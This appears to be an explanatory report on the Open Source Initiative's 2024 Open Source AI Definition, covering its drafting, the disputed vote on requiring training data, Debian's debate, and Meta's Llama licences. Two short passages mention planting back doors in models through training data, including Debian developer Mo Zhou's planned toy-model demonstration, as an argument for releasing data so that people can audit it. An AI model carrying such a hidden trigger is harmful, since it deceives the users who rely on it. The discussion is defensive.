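# The Open Source AI Definition of 2024 and Its Critics

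## What the definition requires and how it was written

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a set of criteria for deciding whether an AI system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 after more than two years of consultation. Since the late 1990s, OSI has maintained the equivalent criteria for ordinary software, the Open Source Definition, which grew out of rules that the programmer Bruce Perens wrote for Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. OSI's board approves software licences that meet this definition. The approval has no legal weight, as the free software news site FOSS Force points out, but companies and governments rely on it because a single accepted list is useful to them. OSI's authority therefore depends on others accepting it, and much of the dispute over the AI definition is about whether they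 should.

The Free Software Foundation, an older campaign group, formulated the four freedoms that open-source software is supposed to give people: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Studying and modifying a program require more than permission. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but people can barely follow, so permission to modify the binary would be of little use. The Open Source Definition therefore requires the source code in the preferred form for modification, meaning the form in which a programmer would choose to work.

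A trained model has no obvious equivalent. Its developers collect training data, write code that filters the data and runs the training, and choose an architecture, the layout of the computation. Training then produces the weights, often billions of numbers, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Running the finished model requires the weights, the architecture and additional "inference" code. The weights resemble a binary in that nobody wrote them or can read them, but people constantly modify them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Slides that the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, published three months after the release record the objection that people have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without ever having Llama's training code. Someone who wants to know why a model is biased,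 or to rebuild it without some of its data, needs far more than the weights. The preferred form therefore depends on which modification someone wants to make.

### The three elements

Version 1.0, as the Open Source Initiative publishes it, settles the matter by listing three things that a developer must release:

- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not necessarily the data itself.
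- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other configuration settings, under OSI-approved terms.

The same requirements apply whether a developer calls a whole system, a model or just the weights "open source". A company that releases only the weights may not call them "open source weights" under this definition, however permissive the licence. Courts have not settled whether anyone can own a set of weights, so the definition leaves that question open, and OSI accepts weights that are either licensed or not covered by any right that would require a licence. Developers may also require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, as some software licences do.

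### The consultation

Work began in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. The Open Source Initiative later reported to its board that these had led it to conclude that a simple translation of the Open Source Definition would not work for AI. In early 2023 its staff proposed a slow process, modelled on the drafting of a well-known software licence, that would finish in 2025. Partner organisations thought this was far too long. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic label in the meantime, and that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It required the definition to have the support of developers, deployers and users of AI, and of people affected by its decisions. It also required positive examples from current practice, which ruled out a standard too strict for any existing system to meet before any drafting had started.

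OSI hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, to run what both called co-design, in which people affected by a decision help make it. In October and November 2023, participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa rewrote the four freedoms for AI, and their wording remains in version 1.0. OSI did not ask these participants to give their names publicly, but it did ask participants in later rounds. People who could not travel complained of being excluded, so the work moved online after one more meeting, in San Jose.

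In February 2024 four groups of volunteers each took one system and voted on which of its components a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The systems were Llama 2; BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience; Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI; and OpenCV, a computer-vision library. Llama 2 and BLOOM had restrictive licences. In the forum thread *Report on working group recommendations*, the open-source lawyer Richard Fontana asked why OSI would study models that had no chance of meeting the definition, when the French company Mistral had released some under a standard open-source licence. OSI replied that licences did not matter at this stage, that it would learn more from dissimilar systems, and that it was working to a fixed release date.

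Next came a trial of the draft on real systems, mostly in May 2024. Volunteers reviewed 13 that their makers described as open. OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require the training data would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, while keeping out Llama, Grok and Phi. It reported these results:

| Result in 2024 | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
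| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These verdicts are rough. Most reviewers could not find enough public documentation to finish their reviews. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of the four people who reviewed Pythia belonged to EleutherAI. OSI published no results for three of the 13 listed systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking), but it did publish one for StarCoder2, which was not on the list. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and OSI later revised the wording on data. The exercise was also somewhat circular, since OSI judged its draft partly by whether it sorted the systems as OSI expected. OSI concluded that it should keep approving licences, as it does for software, and not try to certify AI systems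 individually.

By the autumn, the treatment of training data had become the most contentious part of the text. OSI brought 18 specialists to Paris on 10 and 11 October to work on how developers should design and license datasets, and how governments should regulate them. The think tank Open Future (2025) published the resulting white paper in January, too late to shape version 1.0, but OSI had said that the release did not depend on it. OSI announced the definition 17 days after the workshop, and EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation, SUSE and Bloomberg were among the first to endorse it.

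### The disputed vote on training datasets

OSI's decision not to require the data goes back to the February votes. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good added up the votes for each component across all four groups and all four freedoms, then rated each component by comparing its total with the average. A component with at least twice the average was "required", one with between one and a half times and twice the average was "likely required", and one with between the average and one and a half times the average was "maybe required". The next draft included the "required" and "likely required" components. Joyce explained that the votes fell off sharply below that point, so it "felt like a reasonable place to draw the line". Training datasets, with 20 votes by OSI's count, were "maybe required", so the draft left them out.

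In September 2024 Sam Johnston, who works on AI at the volunteer research lab Kwaai, recounted the votes from the groups' own reports. He posted the result in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *We heard you*:

| Votes that training datasets are required to... | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia group | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
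| OpenCV group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM group | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Johnston's total | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| OSI's original total | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The eight votes were missing because OSI had subtracted the Llama 2 group's negative votes from the combined total. Members of that group could vote minus one, for "not necessary". Joyce then dropped the option as too complicated, so the other three groups never had it. The Llama 2 group could therefore cancel votes from other groups, and two of its eight members worked for Meta. By Johnston's reading of the public spreadsheet, one of the two had voted at every opportunity against requiring data. Nick Vidal of OSI apologised in the same thread, agreed that the negative votes should count as zero, and called Johnston's analysis correct.

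OSI later told its board that it had removed the negative votes, tabulated the results again and reached the same outcome. For training datasets, that holds up. Johnston's published totals cover 27 components and sum to 529, an average of 19.6. The next band starts at one and a half times the average, or 29.4, so training data's 28 votes still mean "maybe required", two votes short. Removing the negative votes raised the score for training data, but it also raised other scores and therefore the average. Johnston thought that four more votes would carry training data all the way to "required", but he seems to have compared his new total with the old, lower average.

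Still, the margin is thin for deciding what a definition requires. Johnston noted that four people had voted for testing data but not for training data. If the two kinds of data are counted as one component, the total becomes 32, enough for "likely required" and a place in the draft. The corrected figures also don't give "the same results" for every component. Training, validation and testing code scores only 25, below the training data, though OSI required it. (Johnston's list has separate rows for some of that code, and including them would return it to the top.) Johnston's own statistical result depends on how many groups he chose. He ran a clustering method that sorts totals into groups, and training data landed among the required components when he asked for two groups but in the middle when he asked for three.

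Adding votes across the four freedoms was a more serious fault than the miscount, because it favoured components that people need for all four. A user can run a model without its training data, so the data was always going to score poorly under "use" and "share". But the definition requires all four freedoms, so if people cannot study a system without its data, the data is necessary, however few votes it gets for the other freedoms.

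Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, had voted that the data was necessary for both study and modification. In his contribution to *We heard you*, he called the arithmetic irrelevant. He thought the votes were evenly split and OSI had made a political decision that it was "entirely entitled to make", but he asked OSI to stop presenting it as the consensus of the groups. The numbers support him, since Johnston found 16 people who had voted to require the data in some respect and OSI's report lists 32 members across the four groups. OSI conceded that neither count showed a consensus, and described the result as a working hypothesis that the trial on real systems had then confirmed. Zacchiroli thought a label as broad as "open source AI" ought to require the data, but he still endorsed version 1.0.

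### Objections to OSI's authority

If the choice was political, it matters who made it and how. Johnston's complaints went well beyond the vote. *The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024), a survey of the critics, quotes the title of one of Johnston's essays, "The OSI lacks competence to define open source AI". On the forum, Johnston appealed to the practice of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards and requires a group to answer an objection, not simply outvote it. OSI replied that it had never meant the process to be democratic, only inclusive and representative of many interests. That is a fair description of what OSI did, but it leaves the board, which had a deadline, as the only body that could weigh the objections.

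Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, objected mainly that OSI had moved too quickly. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he argued that activists should not dictate what openness means outside software without working closely with the writers and artists whose work goes into training sets. He also thought that OSI had far too few generative systems to examine in 2024, so a final definition would inevitably treat the practices of the first companies in the field as legitimate. Kuhn wanted OSI to issue recommendations instead, which it could easily revise, whereas narrowing a definition means taking a label away from people who already use it. OSI could point out in reply that companies were already misusing the term and that waiting would also do harm. Shuji Sado, who has translated OSI's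 texts into Japanese since 1998, reminded the forum that the Open Source Definition went through several years of revision before it reached its stable version, 1.9. FOSS Force (2025) reported that Perens was still arguing a year after the release that the original Open Source Definition applies to AI perfectly well.

Other critics objected to secrecy. One participant recalled asking for documentation of the process in late 2023, when discussion still took place on a closed mailing list, and being told that transparency was not a priority. Sado agreed that the early process was probably neither democratic nor transparent, but added that drafts had been open to public comment at the time and that he had wondered why nobody else was commenting.

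The charge of corporate influence is harder to assess. Sam Johnston, in *The Missing Third Leg*, called the process "the result of corporate capture" and named Cisco and Google among OSI's sponsors. Besides the two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group, the Pythia group included Justin Colannino of Microsoft, whom the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) identifies as a director on OSI's board. These are real conflicts of interest, but the outcome is not what one would expect from capture. Meta's and Microsoft's models failed the 2024 review, and the OSPO Alliance slides concede that none of the leading commercial releases fit the definition. Google's T5 did pass, but it is an old research model, and its listed reviewer came from the University of Tartu. Some companies complained that the process moved too fast and too publicly for them to clear an official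 position with their management. It remains possible that corporate participants helped to keep the training data out of the requirements, but their employers would have gained little from this, since their models fail the definition anyway.

In its list of lessons, OSI conceded much to the critics. It wrote that the pace had at times hindered consensus, that people had misunderstood the purpose of the vote, and that taking feedback only in public had disadvantaged some participants. Next time it would publish a clear plan at the start, allow more time with pauses for reflection, and set up a governance framework with regular reviews.

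### The review since 2024

Kuhn took the argument to OSI's membership in early 2025, when he and Fontana ran for the board on a joint reform platform. OSI excluded both from the final count because they had not signed its board agreement in the form it required, so the election did not establish how members viewed the definition.

OSI had by then accepted that version 1.0 would need work. The OSPO Alliance slides from January 2025 call it "a conversation starter" and propose fixing minor issues and collecting major ones during 2025, then dealing with the major ones in 2026. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) describes a conference session that October, which was due to cover the recommendations going to OSI's board for an updated version.

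OSI took its next visible step a year later, when it held the first of its "salons", small discussion meetings on the future of the definition, in Raleigh on 21 October 2026. It scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The invitation to the Raleigh meeting also asked guests not to share the registration link. This privacy fits OSI's conclusion that public debate had kept some people and companies quiet. It also invites the old complaint about the closed mailing list, especially if a new draft emerges from conversations that outsiders cannot trace. No such draft has appeared. On 1 December 2026, when OSI published *ATO 2026*, a post about a talk on the state of open-source AI, its website still listed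 only version 1.0.

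## Whether training data must be released

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition accepts three kinds of information about training data in place of the data itself. Developers must describe all the data they used, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from, what it covers, how they obtained and selected it, and how they labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list all the training data that is publicly available and all that is available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. They must release these descriptions and lists under OSI-approved terms.

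In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI explains the clause by dividing data into four classes:

| Class | What it covers | What the FAQ asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays online | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
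| Unshareable | Data that the developer has a good reason to withhold, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

The definition does not contain the instruction to share open data, though the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has repeated it several times. OSI's *How we passed the AI conundrums* (October 2024) asks for all the data that developers can legally make available, and OSI's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modification. In the press, BigDATAwire (2024) reported that developers need not release the data, while ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* reported that they must.

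BigDATAwire read the text correctly. This reading often makes little practical difference, because a link to an open dataset is about as useful as a copy. It matters for data that a developer owns and has never published. Suppose a company pays its staff to write a million example conversations for fine-tuning. It holds all the rights and could release them, but they are not publicly available and no third party sells them, so the definition only requires the company to describe them. Under OSI's explanations, the company would have to release them. OSI does not review individual systems, so nobody can enforce the stricter reading. Adding one sentence to the next version of the definition would fix this.

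### The argument that data is source code

The critics' case fits into three steps:

1. The source of a program is whatever determines its behaviour, and whatever people need in order to study and change it.
2. For a trained model, that is the training data.
3. So a model released without its training data is not open source.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that a definition allowing secret training data makes no sense, because for a neural network "the training data is the source code". Bruce Perens, who would apply the original Open Source Definition to AI, also counts the training data as the model's source.

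OSI replied that developers do not program a model the way they program the Linux kernel. The model acquires its abilities in training, often unpredictably, and even its makers struggle to repeat the process exactly. This difference between data and source code does not show that people can do without the data. If nobody can explain a model's behaviour by reading its code, the training data is one of the few other places to look for an explanation.

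OSI's better reply is that researchers and engineers start from the weights when they modify a finished model, and do not necessarily use the training data. In ordinary software, programmers edit the same text that determines what the program does, so the critics can treat the two as one in their opening step. A model's training data largely determines its behaviour, but someone fine-tuning the model can change that behaviour without ever seeing the data.

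Some people conclude from this that the OSAID is too strict, because it demands the full training code and a description of the data from developers whose weights are already useful. In the comments to LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a reader who posts as kleptog argued that people can only run a binary, but they can build on weights, which contain everything in a model. The thousands of Llama variants support this argument. As a smaller example of useful weights, Sam Johnston, the critic who recounted OSI's votes, transcribed OSI's 18 public meetings with Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released with open code and weights but without its data.

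The freedom to modify covers any change, including changes that fine-tuning cannot make. The Debian developer Russ Allbery argued in a message to a Debian mailing list (2025) that weights are enough for some modifications but not all. Allbery also thinks that source code should let people audit a program and see how its makers built it, as well as edit it. Someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can plant a back door, a hidden response to particular prompts, and a company could use the same method to make a model praise the company's products. People who have the data can at least search for the tampering and rebuild a smaller model without it, while people who have only the weights must reverse-engineer the model.

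The Free Software Foundation (FSF) also wants training data released, though it does not consider data to be source code. In slides prepared for the foundation in 2025, Kooyman stated that the non-software parts of a machine-learning application have no equivalent of source code. The FSF concludes instead that users need free training data and the ability to retrain from scratch in order to control their computing. This position is stronger than Schneier's because OSI's objection that data and code are different things does not refute it. The foundation has not finished its criteria, but it has kept to this demand. In March 2026, after finding one of its books in Anthropic's training data, it urged the company to give users the "complete training inputs", according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

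### Debian's postponed decision

Debian had a practical reason to decide the question because its volunteers must judge whether each package is free enough for "main", the core section of its archive. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed that models released under a free licence but without their training data or training program should not qualify. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who seconded the proposal. Debian noted in an appendix that such models might satisfy the OSAID and still fail the proposed test.

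The proposal never reached a vote. Zhou (2025) explained in *withdrawing Proposal A* in May that opponents had too little time to write alternatives and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would expel. Finding out would mean scanning the whole archive for files full of numbers. Zhou also planned to use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, to plant a back door in a toy model, and ask those who consider weights the preferred form for modification to remove it by editing the weights. Allbery agreed with the proposal's aim but supported the withdrawal because the developers had not thought the matter through as well as they had believed.

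In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use AI tools in their work. The winning option, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor forbids these tools. The vote did not cover the status of models released without their training data, which remains open.

### What users can do with each level of access

According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), an open-weight release comes with enough code to compute the exact probabilities that the model assigns to any continuation of a text. This lets researchers study the model's behaviour in detail, but it reveals little about where that behaviour came from.

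| Task | Weights and code to run them | With training code and data information | With the training data too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, using the developer's own methods | Yes, and users can mix in original examples |
| Tracing a bias | Users can measure it in the output | Users can see which groups or sources the data covers | Users can find the examples responsible, with effort |
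| Removing a source | Users can only train the model to suppress its effects | Possible if they can obtain the remaining data and retrain | Possible by retraining |
| Checking for test contamination (exam questions in the training data) | Indirect signs only, such as recited answers | Possible where the lists lead to the actual text | Users can search for the questions |
| Retraining | No | Only on data they collect or buy | Yes, if they can afford the computing |

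How much the middle column is worth depends on the kind of data, and so does the effect of a rule requiring release.

OSI's example involving patient records is a model that detects bone cancer in X-rays. A second hospital could fine-tune the weights on its own scans, or use the code and the description to assemble a similar dataset and train a new model, but it could not inspect the original scans. If the model misses tumours in young patients, the description may show that the first hospital had few of them, but it won't show that someone mislabelled their scans unless the first hospital had noticed. In its post on the "conundrums", OSI says the developer should also supply an anonymised sample, which would help, but the definition does not require one.

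A data mandate would not give anyone these records, since the hospital cannot lawfully release them. It would only prevent the model from being called open source. The FSF accepts that consequence. In a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), the FSF says it would call such a model nonfree but regard its use as possibly "ethically excusable", provided that the software is free and users can retrain the model. The FSF and OSI therefore agree that people may build and use medical models, but disagree about what to call them. Johnston replied that developers could also train on records from patients who consent to publication. That is true, but such datasets would probably be smaller and less representative.

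The law often treats training on scraped web pages differently from republishing them. All Things Open cites the EU's exceptions for text and data mining, which let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. A text may also be in the public domain in one country but not in another. These are good reasons not to require an openly licensed copy of every page, but many critics no longer ask for one. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, Johnston would settle for data that anyone can download, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that Amazon hosts for free.

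If a developer used a fixed archive of that kind and published its filtering code, as the OSAID requires, another laboratory could reconstruct the dataset fairly closely, search it for test questions, remove a website and retrain the model. If the developer used its own crawler instead, the list of addresses would become less useful as pages changed or disappeared. OSI acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future standards. For web text, the two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, and mainly about whether somebody has to keep a copy of the pages.

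A model trained on purchased data, such as licensed news articles or stock photographs, can meet the definition if the developer names the seller. OSI compares this to open hardware with a component that people have to buy. But the definition doesn't limit the price or require the seller to offer everyone the same terms, so a user may have the freedom to study the system but be unable to get the data needed to do so. Johnston considered purchased data more dangerous than secret data, because owners of valuable archives are the most likely to sue people who rely on the label. Purchased data is also the hardest class to defend, because a company that buys restricted data has chosen to accept the restriction, whereas a hospital has a legal duty to its patients.

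EleutherAI's Pythia is a family of 16 language models of different sizes. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), all of them were trained on the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI published the 825 GiB dataset, called the Pile, along with copies of the models at successive stages of training. Researchers can therefore determine which data a model had been trained on by a given point and test how changing the data alters the result, which they could not do with only a description of the data.

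The legal challenge to the Pile shows the weakness of requiring developers to release training data. If the dataset's hosts had to take it down, Pythia would stop being open source under such a rule, even though neither the weights nor EleutherAI's conduct had changed. Under the OSAID it would keep its status, but that status would not reflect the loss to new researchers, who could not do the work still open to people with copies of the data.

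### Fully open models and the "niche"

OSI's most important practical argument is that a data mandate would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because freely shareable data is "a tiny fraction" of what powerful systems need. Several fully open models released since then allow a check:

- **Comma**, two models trained on the Common Pile, a dataset that *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents as the largest made exclusively of openly licensed text.
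- **SmolLM3**, a small model that *Puro-2B* (2026) includes in its survey of open training recipes.
- **Olmo 3**, the latest of the Allen Institute for AI's main models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025).
- **Instella-MoE**, trained on AMD's chips and described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).
- **Apertus**, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe its second generation.

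Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1 | 7 billion | 1 or 2 trillion tokens | Comparable to models trained on as much unlicensed text |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | About 11 trillion tokens | Competitive with several larger compact models |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | About a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 | Ahead of Google's Gemma 3 27B, close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B |
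| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token | Published mixture | Averages 73.2 after full training, level with or ahead of open-weight models with similar active size |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens of text, then 4 trillion (8B) or 2 trillion (70B) of text, images and audio | The 8B model follows instructions better than every model compared, including open-weight ones |

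Whether OSI was right depends on what a mandate would demand. If all the data had to carry an open licence, OSI's worry about quantity would be reasonable. Comma kept pace with models trained on equal amounts of text, but open-weight developers use far more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that Alibaba gave a maximum of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen 2.5. The larger Comma run used a ninth of that. If the data only had to be available for download, as Johnston proposed, the supply would be much greater. The Apertus developers found 15 trillion tokens, a substantial share of what a capable language model needs, even though they excluded restrictively licensed material and removed the pages of website owners who had opted out, including from older crawls.

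Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are increasingly rare and "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". The favourable results in the table come from the developers' own comparisons, mostly with models of similar size. But a shortage of lawful data does not seem to be the main cause. Xu and colleagues blame the rarity on the rising cost and complexity of development, and Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 with far less text than Apertus used. OSI's argument is much stronger for medicine and other fields that depend on private records, where more money would not make the data publishable.

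Cost also limits what people can do with released data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on fully open search agents, observes that most research groups could not afford to retrain the larger OLMo models. It also cites DR Tulu, a research agent whose training pipeline is published but whose underlying open-weight model was trained on undisclosed data. Still, searching a dataset costs far less than retraining on it, and small models are affordable to retrain. Puro-2B's makers say training it cost under $5,090.

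### One label or two

Just before the release, Karsten Wade, a participant in the drafting, proposed a compromise that would have kept a single label. Models trained on open and public data could qualify, but not those trained on obtainable or unshareable data. Pythia and many models trained on web text could have met this requirement, while the hospital's model and the one trained on purchased data could not. Johnston said the compromise would resolve nearly all the outstanding objections, including his own, but OSI kept all four classes.

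The other compromise is to have two tiers, with "open source" for models released with their training data and "open weights" for those released without it. Schneier suggested this for medical models. The terms are already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says "open-weight" is the more accurate name for most models that people call open source, and it lists fully open models separately. A draft Open Weight Definition adapts the rules for software licences to weights and does not require the release of training data.

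Two tiers would end the argument over whether Pythia and a hospital's model deserve the same name. But they would also put the hospital, which published all its code and a full account of its records, in the same class as a company that published only model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* proposes to avoid this by stating which components of each model are open and on what terms. That is more informative, but harder to put in a procurement rule or a headline.

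OSI answers that its definition sets a minimum, and that others can require more. Debian already accepts only open-source programs that run on several kinds of hardware, and a buyer could likewise insist on open-source AI with open data. This works for buyers who know to ask for the data, but others may assume from the words "open source" that they can inspect what went into the model, as they can with software. The strongest case for a second tier is therefore that the better-known name, "open source," should go to the models for which that assumption is true.

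## Meta's Llama licences and the charge of open-washing

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the critics who want training data released agree that Meta's Llama models are not open source, though Meta has called them that since July 2023. Critics call this open-washing, which means describing a product as open source when its licence or missing components deny people the freedoms associated with the term.

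AI companies open-wash in two ways. Some publish weights under a licence that restricts who may use them or for what purpose. Stability AI, for example, described its Stable Diffusion image models as open but made businesses with over $1 million in annual revenue buy a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Others choose a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, but withhold the training code and any useful account of the data. Meta restricts the use of Llama and also withholds its training code and a useful account of its data.

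### The licence terms

Meta offered the first Llama, in February 2023, only for non-commercial research. From Llama 2 onwards it let most companies use the models for free, on terms that changed with each version:

| Term | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission | Need Meta's permission |
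| Acceptable use policy | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Using outputs to improve other language models | Banned | Banned | Allowed, subject to the naming rule | Allowed, subject to the naming rule |
| Names of derived models | No rule | Must begin with "Llama 3" | Must begin with "Llama" | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Developers based in the EU | Same rights as others | Same rights as others | Same rights as others | No rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text |

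A company with more than 700 million monthly users must request a licence, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion", according to the Llama 3 text quoted in Maffulli's *Open Source and AI*. Until Meta grants one, the company has none of the rights in the agreement. A messaging service with 900 million users, for example, has none of the four freedoms and could not even fine-tune the model for an internal experiment. But the licence counts users only in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million a year later keeps its rights to that version, though not to the next one. The clause therefore affects a small group of large companies that Meta could have listed by name on release day. An open-source licence may not exclude anyone, even through a clause that few developers will ever notice.

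Llama's use policy bans many uses that are already illegal, but it also bans legal ones, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure and transport. A railway that used Llama to help run its signals would breach the policy however carefully its engineers had tested the system, so it lacks the freedom to use the model for any purpose. In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama despite the military ban, but the four freedoms are supposed to make such permission unnecessary.

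Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) barred people from using the model "or any output or results" to improve other language models. A laboratory that generated practice questions with Llama 2 and trained its own small model on them would have broken the licence. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1, its most important relaxation of the terms. The *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets the laboratory train and distribute its model, but the model's name must begin with "Llama", even if the laboratory used only Llama's outputs. The Open Source Definition lets authors protect their reputation by requiring modified versions to carry a different name, whereas Meta's rule makes other people's models advertise Llama. If another company also required its own name to come first, nobody could lawfully distribute a model built from both companies' models. Meta also requires a short attribution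 notice, as many open-source licences do.

With Llama 3.2, Meta began withholding the rights to its multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, having complained that European regulation was unpredictable. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps this restriction, which covers the whole generation because both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. The policy exempts end users, so a developer in Lisbon may not run, modify or share Llama 4 but may use an app that a company in Boston has built on it. In August 2026 Meta still listed EU restrictions on its developer site.

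### The accusations and Meta's reply

Within days of Llama 2's release in 2023, OSI objected that the licence was not open source. It repeated the objection for the Llama 3 series in February 2025 and also criticised the treatment of Europeans. The Free Software Foundation classified the Llama 3.1 licence as nonfree in January 2025. People with no stake in the argument classify the Llama 2 licence similarly. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database that helps companies check their software, lists it as "Proprietary Free", meaning that it costs nothing but restricts the user.

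Academic critics have focused on what companies withhold. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University surveyed more than 45 generative systems in 2024 and concluded that many of those described as open source were "open weight" at best. SiliconANGLE reported similar findings from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the AI Now Institute and the Signal Foundation, who added that most of the models need more computing power than most developers can afford. No licence can remove this limit on who benefits from openness.

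Meta rejected the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on the day it appeared. A spokesperson said "there is no single open source AI definition" because earlier definitions of open source do not cover the complexity of current models. The company told the German technology site heise online (*AI definition*) that Llama was "free and open" and that the restrictions "help protect people".

OSI, the Free Software Foundation and many Debian developers define open-source AI differently, but they disagree about models far more open than Llama, and none of them accepts a licence that excludes some users and uses. The complexity of AI does not explain Meta's terms, since a cap on the number of users would also disqualify a word processor from being open source. Protecting people is a better reason, at least for the use policy, and a company may sensibly prefer a cautious licence to an open-source one,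 but the restricted model is still not open source. Nor does protecting people explain why the licence treats a company with 800 million users differently from one with 600 million, or a developer in Lisbon differently from one in London.

### Llama under a permissive licence

Meta could re-release Llama 4 under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work if they keep its notices. Everyone would then have the freedoms to use and share the model. The messaging service, the railway and the developer in Lisbon would gain the rights they now lack, and the laboratory could name its own model as it liked.

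Even if Meta released Llama 4 under a permissive licence, users would still know very little about how Meta made it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4*, a component-by-component assessment, records the data behind the base model as "A mix of publicly available" and other material, which is far too little information for a skilled person to build an equivalent. Llama 4 would therefore still fail the OSAID, as do permissively licensed open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and much of Alibaba's Qwen family. OpenAI accurately presented gpt-oss as "open-weight". If it had called the same files, under the same licence, open source, OSI could have accused it of open-washing.

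Meta has since tried something close to this. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reported that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights" under Apache 2.0. Anyone may use those weights commercially, including Meta's largest rivals. But the release still fails the OSAID, and outsiders would find this model especially hard to rebuild. Meta trained it on data generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

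The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms". Meta calls it "open-weight", and in the announcement uses the words "open-source" only for somebody else's app. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found these conditions in the licence:

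- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence.
- Users must accept an acceptable use policy.
- These terms extend to derived models and to outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on the outputs.

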